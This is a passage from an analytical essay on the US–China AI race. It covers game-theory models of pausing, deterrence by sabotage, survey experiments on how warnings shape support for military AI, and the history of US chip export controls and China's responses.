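For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), a mutual pause is stable if catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. When that ratio reaches about 8.9, each country would pause even if the other raced. Between those thresholds, the countries are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty has a similar effect. A country that is very far behind will keep to a pause only if its ratio is at least about 4.2, so it has to fear catastrophe more than the leader does.

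The "pause" in this model is unusually attractive because it removes all risk of catastrophe and somebody still wins the race safely. A real moratorium might only postpone the danger, or prevent anyone from getting the benefits. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though this doesn't affect the algebra.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the Bletchley summit. They say this holds if the other variables stay the same, but according to the backfire claim, warnings also raise *W*. The paper therefore shows that enough fear could make restraint rational, but it can't show that warnings have moved governments toward restraint.

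A forum essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), argues that the stability of restraint depends on the probability of catastrophe and on how bad catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes stable once the risk passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. A reader replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging might value winning far more than these ratios assume. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. None of this work measures what officials in Washington or Beijing believe about the benefits of winning or the risk of catastrophe, and those beliefs determine which game they are playing.

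### Reassurance, winning or sabotage

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue for reassurance in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026. They say that by racing, the United States risks being overtaken, provoking a war or losing control of AI. In their view, China is not yet racing but may feel forced to start if Americans keep saying that a race is on. They therefore want Washington to invite Chinese experts to existing safety forums and share methods for controlling AI. Both steps would be worth taking even if only a shortage of chips was holding China back, because a Chinese accident could hurt Americans too.

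Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, is more confident about competing. Rendall and colleagues quote his description of AI as part of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen" and his view that America "can compete—and win." Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of Athens' rise. Allison is also open to negotiating, and in 2023 he and Henry Kissinger wrote an essay called *The Path to AI Arms Control*. Defenders of NATO's 1983 missile deployments would point out that strength and diplomacy can work together.

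Speed might also reduce some dangers. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether the greater risk comes from the race or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody is sure who is ahead. If the ambiguity is the greater risk, there is a case for getting through that period quickly, as Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter. But trying to win helps only if the winner can control what it builds, and it gives the losing side a reason to act before the race is over.

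*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that fear of a rival could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, while Schmidt and Wang had helped to spread the story of a race with China. The paper's main proposal is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centers.

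This idea is attractive because it needs very little trust. In the game above, with a prize of 8 and a risk of 0.2, restraint failed because racing alone yielded 4.4, compared with about 3 for restraint. If sabotage has a 32% chance of stopping the project before it does any good or harm, racing alone also yields about 3. Any higher chance makes restraint stable again.

The threat is less convincing if we consider the position of the country that has to carry it out. If that country holds back while its rival races, its expected payoff is −2. Sabotage with a 32% chance of success raises this by about 0.6, so it is worth attempting only if the chance of starting a war as bad as the catastrophe is below about 6%. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one going to war over activity that looks harmless. They also doubt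 that cyberattacks alone would be enough. But they add that a government might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Nuclear deterrence is simpler than deterrence by sabotage because nuclear punishment follows an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would have to happen before a rival finished building a dangerous AI, when a government could see a data center from space but not what the models inside were learning. An ordinary breakdown might also look like sabotage. A country could best protect its computing centers by hiding, dispersing and burying them, but its rival would see this as preparation for a secret race. Threatening sabotage to deter an aggressor could therefore set off the escalation it was meant to prevent.

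Warnings could add to this danger. Rendall and colleagues observe that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which leads them to underrate the risk of losing control of it but also makes a preventive war less likely. If scientists persuaded them that it was real and close, they might want to race less but have a stronger reason to attack a rival that was still racing.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States more resilient and better able to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. In the game, this improves the payoff from holding back alone. If resilience raised that payoff from 0 to 0.5 before accounting for the risk of catastrophe, with a prize of 5 and a risk of 0.2, the trust a country needs to hold back would fall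 from 44% to 29%. This looks like the safest of the American strategies while China's aims remain uncertain, though it would do little to prevent loss of control over AI.

### What behavior would show which model fits

If the spiral model fits China, its AI program should speed up after American pressure by more than technical progress alone would explain, and it should slow down, or at least stop accelerating, when the pressure eases. If the deterrence model fits, China should respond to American concessions with new demands or a faster program, and become more cautious when Washington is firm. Washington has tightened and loosened its chip controls often enough for a partial test.

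A friendly gesture is evidence of peaceful motives only if an aggressor would be reluctant to make it. Sharing safety research is therefore weak evidence, since a selfish state would benefit from it too. Accepting foreign inspectors at the largest data centers would be much stronger evidence, as would China keeping to a limit on training while its companies were catching up. Similarly, Gorbachev's acceptance of unequal missile cuts was more convincing than his speeches.

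Chinese officials can apply the same tests to the United States. Aschenbrenner promised that an American lead would leave time for safety. If the United States slowed down at a dangerous moment, giving up part of its lead, or accepted limits while it was still ahead, China would have reason to think that it wanted security and not dominance. If the United States used every advance to seek military superiority, Chinese advocates of the deterrence model would have a good case.

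Such gestures are risky in AI. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when others can tell offense from defense and neither has the advantage. AI does not meet the first condition and may not meet the second. A concession may therefore be convincing only if it would harm the state that makes it if the other side cheated.

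Jervis addresses this problem by dividing a large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's behavior before risking much. The US–China incident channel could start this way. If both governments promptly reported accidents that embarrassed them, each would gain some evidence about the other at little risk. Small steps work because a country that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. But a country that thought it was months away from a decisive advantage might no longer care about those benefits, and years of honest reporting would not show what it would do in that position.

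## What surveys and experiments show about threat messages

Researchers can test whether a warning about AI mainly raises people's estimate of the danger or of the prize by randomly assigning people to read the warning, a different message or no message, and then comparing their answers. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the message. Only a few experiments have tested messages about an AI race, and their participants were members of the public.

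### The 2018 arms-race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a survey of 2,000 American adults that the firm YouGov ran in June 2018. Everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more, and the rest read one of three short news articles:

- One argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
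- One warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this worsened the arms race. They also said whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

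The Musk article lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The figure probably describes a shift in average agreement rather than 27 people in every 100 changing sides, and the survey's summary says support decreased "slightly". The article did not make people noticeably more willing to cooperate, and the other two articles had no detectable effect on views of either military investment or cooperation.

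The appeal to humanity did not make Americans want to outspend China, contrary to what the backfire claim might suggest, but it did not increase support for restraint either. The nationalist article may have failed because all participants had already read that a race was under way. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 500 people, so an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) could have gone undetected.

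It is not obvious why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's didn't, but the chapter's explanation is based on whether people saw a trade-off between arming and cooperating. Many respondents thought countries could do both. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. People who had read the Musk article were more likely to treat the policies as incompatible. The researchers concluded that anyone warning of an arms race has to explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely.

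The survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT, and Musk has since started an AI company and become a much more partisan figure.

### When a rival builds the weapon first

Later surveys have found that Americans are more willing to accept AI weapons if other countries develop them. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 survey in which 30% supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45% if adversaries were doing the same. In a 2025 Gallup poll, Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48% to 39%, but 53% were in favor if other nations developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded.

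These are answers to hypothetical questions. *AI on the Battlefield?* gives better evidence, from a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans. People who read that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons supported such weapons more. News that allies were developing them also raised support, so fear of an enemy can't be the whole explanation. Competition from other countries did not reduce support for global limits on battlefield AI.

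This experiment best supports the step in the backfire claim where a rival responds in kind. It also suggests that responding in kind need not weaken support for arms control, at least among the public. But respondents read about foreign weapons programs, not about the dangers of AI. A government that wanted to avoid this effect would have to hide or stop its weapons programs, and keeping quiet about the risk of extinction from AI would not help.

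The type of enemy seems to make little difference to public support for autonomous weapons. For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about the risk of an autonomous weapon misidentifying its target, and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the enemy's identity had no significant effect, and people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk. Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall.

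Arguing that a weapon is necessary does seem to persuade the public. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that public support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary.

### People who see more risk and want more military AI

One large study seems to support the backfire claim more directly. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, for *Beyond Killer Robots*. Respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also judged whether AI would put many people out of work, take away control over people's lives, help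 parties manipulate voters, or threaten humanity's existence.

People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favorable to military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted in their preregistration. On seven-point scales, people who rated the risks one point higher were on average 0.10 points more supportive (95% interval 0.08 to 0.12), after the researchers adjusted for other attitudes, age, gender and education. An extra point on AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support, and an extra point on willingness to use military force with 0.17. The association with risk was fairly consistent across countries.

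Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may reason as the security dilemma predicts. These people think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, expect other armies to use it, and conclude that their own army needs it too. Alternatively, a high rating for risk may only mean that the respondent thinks AI is important. The researchers say they can't tell these explanations apart with their data.

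People with more confidence in international rules were also more supportive of military AI, again by 0.10 points and again contrary to what the researchers expected. Because both unexpected results are in the same direction, another possible explanation is that some respondents simply rate most statements highly.

The study's main limitation is that nobody in it received a warning. Respondents answered the questions only once, so the results don't show which attitude came first. Enthusiasts for military AI may read more about it and so learn more about its dangers. People who follow the news closely may come to believe both that AI is risky and that armies need it. In either case, a new warning could raise the public's sense of risk without changing its support for military AI.

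Even if the figures did describe causes, a real warning would change several beliefs at once. If it raised someone's rating of AI's risks by one point and lowered their rating of its benefits by a quarter point, the two effects on their support for military AI would nearly cancel (+0.10 and −0.11). If it raised the risk rating by the same amount but also made AI sound useful, raising the benefits rating by a quarter point, support would rise by about 0.21.

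Distrust of China was not associated with greater support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan, which counts against the idea that public fear of China drives that support. Distrust of Russia was associated with greater support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland.

### What warnings about AI do to its popularity

In experiments, people who read about AI's dangers expect less benefit from it. In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words about either AI's benefits for health care, jobs, safety and education or its risks in those areas. On seven-point scales, those who read about the risks rated AI's expected effects 0.80 points worse than people who saw only the definition. They were also 0.67 points less supportive of developing AI further and 0.21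 points more supportive of federal regulation. The article about benefits raised support for development by 0.24 points and did not reduce support for regulation.

The risks in that article were mostly everyday ones, such as surveillance and lost jobs. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it, 58% among those who read no message, and 59% among those who read a hopeful sentence. One sentence is a weak intervention, but support was lower among those who read the warning, as people who issue such warnings would want.

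Longer exposure can shift views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 audience members answered the same questions before and after a talk and a debate at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs. The respondents had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

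Most of this research measures whether warnings change people's opinions of AI, not whether people want their country to build it first. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for instance, includes a "Doomsday" group that reads articles about severe risks, mainly to check that one reading session can shift opinions. The experiments weaken one version of the backfire claim, that warnings about AI's dangers mostly convince people it is powerful and make them want more of it. The American public seems to want less. But the 2024 article and the single sentence didn't mention China, and a rival would give people a reason to want the technology despite its dangers.

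In a study of 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about existential risk raised people's estimates of the danger the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A more hopeful message did more to increase support for regulation, partly by persuading people that regulation could work.

McGillen's doctoral thesis, *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies* (2021), reports four experiments on securitizing moves, which present an issue as a security threat. Messages that aroused fear and then reduced it were the most effective at convincing people of a threat and winning support for a response. When a message left people frightened, they were more likely to react defensively, for example by belittling the message or feeling manipulated, and support was lower. Existential fear, meaning dread of death, made no difference.

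This suggests how warning people that AI may kill everyone could make them more receptive to warnings about China. If they hear no convincing remedy, they stay afraid, and somebody else can offer them one. "Build it before they do" is easier to picture than an international inspection system. But this is a guess, because frightened people in the experiments did not get to choose between the two remedies.

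### Wanting to lead and wanting to be careful

Most Americans think it is important for the United States to lead in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans from RAND's American Life Panel, a standing group of respondents. When rating the importance of American leadership out of ten, 37% gave it a ten and 72% gave it at least six. The figures for concern about Chinese leadership were almost identical.

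People who said they were more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about China leading. RAND takes this to mean that many Americans care about leadership because of the technology's opportunities, and that worry about China comes from broader attitudes to the country. That interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on another correlation.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a newer survey, found less enthusiasm for American leadership in AI. In June 2026, 43% of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. The surveys' questions differ too much to show that enthusiasm has fallen. Republicans (54%) were much more likely than Democrats (34%) to call American leadership extremely or very important. Only 12% of Americans thought their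 country was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead.

Neither survey asked what people would give up for the lead in AI. When pollsters do ask, more people usually choose caution. In April 2026, most voters preferred stricter rules on AI even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The firm found a similar result among 2,299 voters a year earlier. In a 2024 poll reported by TIME, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build such systems as fast as possible to outpace China.

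The 2024 poll came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution, and a question's wording can strongly affect the result. In the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% when the question was about testing top models on national-security grounds to 78% when voters had to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation. Because these questions described different proposals, the gap doesn't show that security language puts voters off. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to support the security testing, by 65% to 56%.

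An international experiment avoids some of these problems. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of made-up regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the choices show how much each feature mattered. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They also preferred international rules to national ones, by about a quarter as much, and this preference was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

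The two leading AI powers differed from the rest. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese preference for safety was also weak and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.072). People in China may be careful about what they tell a pollster, which would make these figures less reliable.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as risky favor safety-first rules more strongly, while Jungherr and colleagues found that such people are slightly more favorable to military AI. These results are compatible because, as in 2018, many people seem to want both protection from AI and an army that has it. They may not see a conflict until somebody points it out.

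### Why this says little about leaders

The backfire claim is about presidents, party leaders and their advisers, but these experiments did not recruit them. In surveys of local officials in the United States, Republicans moved toward majority support for regulating AI between 2022 and 2023, but those officials don't decide whether to race China.

People closer to power also differ from the public. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 120 AI experts with 400 American voters. The voters thought AI's risks were more likely and more harmful, and more of them wanted to slow down. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks. Lundgren and Tallberg found that well-educated, well-paid professionals and managers cared less than others about putting safety before innovation.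 If officials resemble experts and professionals, surveys of the public will overstate how cautious officials are.

One pilot asked 42 members of a Telegram channel to imagine being a leader. About half read that China's AI had begun improving itself and that their advisers recommended a military strike. In that group, 38% approved the strike, yet the group as a whole gave somewhat higher odds of future US–China cooperation than the other participants did. Each group had only about twenty people, so the pilot is useful mainly as a design for a larger study.

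A survey respondent reads one message, answers at once and faces no consequences for the answer. An official who hears the same warning also reads intelligence reports on the rival, takes calls from company heads, and has to defend a budget and consider how the other government will react.

Public opinion still limits what elected leaders can do, and polls suggest that American voters would tolerate much more restraint on AI than their government has shown. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach to AI fits public preferences less well than the European or Chinese approach. A government can therefore race to develop AI even if the public hasn't asked it to.

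Averages are also a poor guide to what a few powerful people will do. Suppose an extinction warning lowers support for building AI by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale in 99 people out of 100, and raises it by three points in the other person. Average support falls by about 0.07 points, so the warning would appear to have worked in a survey. But if the person whose support rose advises a president, the warning may still have sped up the race.

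## Export controls on AI chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe support the controls as a way to gain time to make AI safe. Critics reply that the controls lead Beijing to treat AI as a weapon it must be able to build alone. These claims are easier to test than most claims about speeches and summits, because Washington has tightened and loosened the controls several times on known dates, and China has often responded within days.

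### How the controls work

According to the official summary reprinted by Visual Compliance (2023), the first rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them, some chipmaking equipment, and certain work by Americans, who now needed a license to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. The rule also applied to chips made in Taiwan or South Korea, because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software. Exporters had to apply for a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which would normally refuse.

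A chip needed a license if it reached two limits. The first was on a speed score, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 5,000, just over the limit of 4,800. The second limit was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because thousands of chips have to work together to train a large model.

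Nvidia soon designed the H800 for China, with full speed but slower connections between chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the interviewer Jordan Schneider in early 2025 that developers had found quite early how to train models despite this limitation. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, so speed alone could trigger the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 for speed but reads its memory faster than the H100, then Nvidia's best chip. Inference, or running a finished model, depends mostly on fast memory. Reasoning models, which appeared a year later, do a lot of inference, so the H20 became more useful after the government had set the limit that allowed it.

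According to *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024), the government added 140 organizations in December 2024 to the Entity List, whose members cannot receive controlled goods without a license. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which is used in AI chips, and additional chipmaking equipment.

### The H20, the H200 and the rule of November 2026

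President Biden's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but it reversed this decision in the summer after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips.

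In December 2025 the administration approved sales of the H200 to China, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* reports that in January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The head of the export control office later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

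Until November 2026 the controls also had a large gap. They restricted where chips went but not who used them, so a Chinese company could legally rent time on Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia or Thailand. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this, effective three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides companies based in China with computing power above a total score of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, which is enough for a startup but too few for a company training a leading model. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

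The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. The day after the rule came out, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

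### The safety case

Amodei set out the safety case for controls in his interview with Schneider. He said that if the United States and China are level at every stage, both have good reasons to keep going, and anyone who proposes an American safety law will hear that China would jump ahead, an objection he thinks is correct. Holding a rival back lets a country stay ahead without speeding up and leaving itself less time for care. He argued, much as Aschenbrenner had, that if controls put the United States two years ahead, it could spend six months of that lead on safety and still be in front.

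Controls might also keep the number of leading developers small. In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier, and one in China. A single law can bind all the American companies, so that none of them loses business to the others by being careful, but no law binds companies in both countries. If there are fewer developers outside the law's reach, a careful company has less reason to fear losing out to a reckless one.

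The remaining part of the case, about bargaining, comes from Amodei's 2024 proposal for an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would limit its rivals' access to chips. He wrote that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world."

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei focused less on safety. He expected AI smarter than nearly all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He said the controls were meant to keep China from military dominance, not from better medicine. But the same chips serve both purposes, and a Chinese official who read the essay would learn that the head of an American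 company hoped China would stay behind permanently.

The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against America's security interests. He thinks the coalition would lose control of what it built, since nobody knows how to control such a system. Amodei's two-year lead would address Tegmark's objection only if the leader really stopped to work on that problem and six months were enough to solve it.

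The American lead was also much shorter than two years. Amodei himself estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek, the leading Chinese developer, had come close to matching American models seven to ten months older. A six-month pause would have used up most of that lead. Eight years earlier, he had warned that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

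### What people worried about catastrophe contributed

The Cairo Review essay traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that chips are the easiest part of AI to regulate. Researchers concerned with AI safety developed this idea, notably in a 2018 paper on malicious uses of AI. They worried about misuse by anyone, but the essay argues that the concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, and that former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought compute governance into the Biden administration.

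The officials who made the export controls gave ordinary strategic reasons for them, though the controls are a good example of the thing to be protected shifting from humanity to the nation. The stated aim in 2023 was to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Three weeks before the first rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that America had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Washington had already cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chip factories in 2020, and theories about AGI played no part in that decision.

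The safety researchers probably had more influence on which technology the government restricted, and how precisely, than on whether it restricted anything. They have also supplied some of the most alarming language. In January 2026, Amodei said that selling AI chips to China was like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO*).

### The charge against the controls

The Cairo Review essay makes the fullest case that controls backfire. It argues that the controls persuade Beijing that Washington sees AI as a decisive strategic advantage, give Chinese companies a reason to replace American suppliers, provoke retaliation over minerals, and make it impossible to agree on safety rules. It also warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where most of their chips come from. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the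 AI Race* similarly describes a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere.

American officials have stated their intentions openly. The November rule was meant to hinder Chinese companies' use of American chips "to train advanced SI models", in wording quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", Trump's term, so a Chinese reader could mistake a rule about ordinary models for an attempt to keep superintelligence from China. The chairman of the House committee on China called China "our foremost enemy" when welcoming the rule, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

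Still, Beijing's 2017 national plan, written before the controls, already called AI a strategic technology and discussed its use in defense.

### What China did after each change

If the spiral model is right, pressure should produce hostile responses and relief should calm them. The deterrence model predicts the reverse.

| Date | American step | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip controls | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December |
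| October 17, 2023 | Closed the H800 gap | Export permits for graphite, three days later |
| December 2, 2024 | Added 140 organizations to the Entity List | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, the next day |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws and discouraged purchases |
| September 29, 2025 | Extended the Entity List to subsidiaries | Sweeping rare-earth controls, ten days later |
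| December 2025 | Approved H200 sales | Refused most deliveries |
| November 16, 2026 | Restricted renting chips abroad | Threatened countermeasures the next day, but went ahead with the Trump–Xi meeting |

China did retaliate, and the timing in 2024 and 2025 leaves little doubt that American export controls were the cause. The exception is China's rare-earth licensing of April 2025, which was a response to tariffs. The Chinese controls of October 2025 copied the American design. They applied to foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and set up individual reviews for sales that might support advanced chips or military AI. This is close to the last step of the backfire claim, in which a rival responds in kind.

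Easing the controls did not have the calming effect that the spiral model predicts, since China turned down most of the chips it was newly allowed to buy. A defender of the model can answer that the easing came too late. After three years of controls, no sensible Chinese planner would rely on a supplier whose government could change its mind again, and in November 2026 it did. If that is right, the controls did damage that easing them could not undo. Beijing may also have wanted its own chip industry all along and seen no reason to let Nvidia take that industry's customers.

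The deterrence model doesn't fit the evidence much better. American firmness led China to retaliate with rare-earth controls in October 2025, and the retaliation worked. Weeks later, Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, while China suspended its new controls. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States backs down when China stands firm.

China's latest response is more ambiguous. Its commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures "if the US persists", but also asked for talks (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought the rule gave China more reason to preserve its relationship with Trump, because Beijing blamed other people in the administration for it (quoted in China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). China could easily retaliate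 by letting the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony expire later that month, as scheduled.

### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-reliance?

China's drive to make its own chips began well before 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and a year later its *Made in China 2025* plan set targets for replacing foreign chips. It added a second fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. Huawei launched its Ascend 910, an AI training chip, in 2019.

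The second fund was about 47% larger than the first, and the third about 69% larger than the second, which fits a program that was already growing and then sped up somewhat. Some of the extra money was probably a response to the controls, but by 2024 China also had the AI boom to respond to.

Production figures give the charge less support. By China's official count, its factories made 202 billion chips in 2019, 359 billion in 2021 and 451 billion in 2024. Output grew by 78% in the two years to 2021 and by only 26% in the next three. But most of these are simple chips for cars and appliances, and the pandemic inflated demand for them, so the totals are weak evidence about AI.

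Export controls brought Huawei customers for its AI chips who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but they also denied its suppliers the best chipmaking equipment. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips at the authorities' urging, but had gone back to Nvidia's after repeated failures.

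That could change. Brussels Report cites a December 2025 Reuters investigation, which found that Chinese scientists had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the most advanced chips. The Dutch government, under American pressure, had kept these machines out of China since 2019. The prototype supports the general claim that denying a country a technology makes it try harder to build its own, but work on the prototype, too, started before the 2022 rule.

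Amodei argues that none of this matters much, because he expects the decisive period for AI to end by 2030 and thinks Chinese chips may take 10 to 15 years to catch up. His argument is consistent, but it makes the policy a bet on powerful AI arriving soon. If powerful AI takes until 2040, the controls will have given the United States a temporary lead and China a strong chip industry.

### Smuggling, rented chips and copied outputs

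The controls have limited Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will fail, but acknowledges that they restrict Chinese companies' computing power.

Large numbers of restricted chips have also reached China despite the export controls. Amodei argued in 2025 that smugglers might hide $1 billion of chips but not $10 billion, and that a million chips might be difficult to smuggle. By December 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power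 between 750,000 and a million chips, about as many as Amodei thought might be difficult to smuggle.

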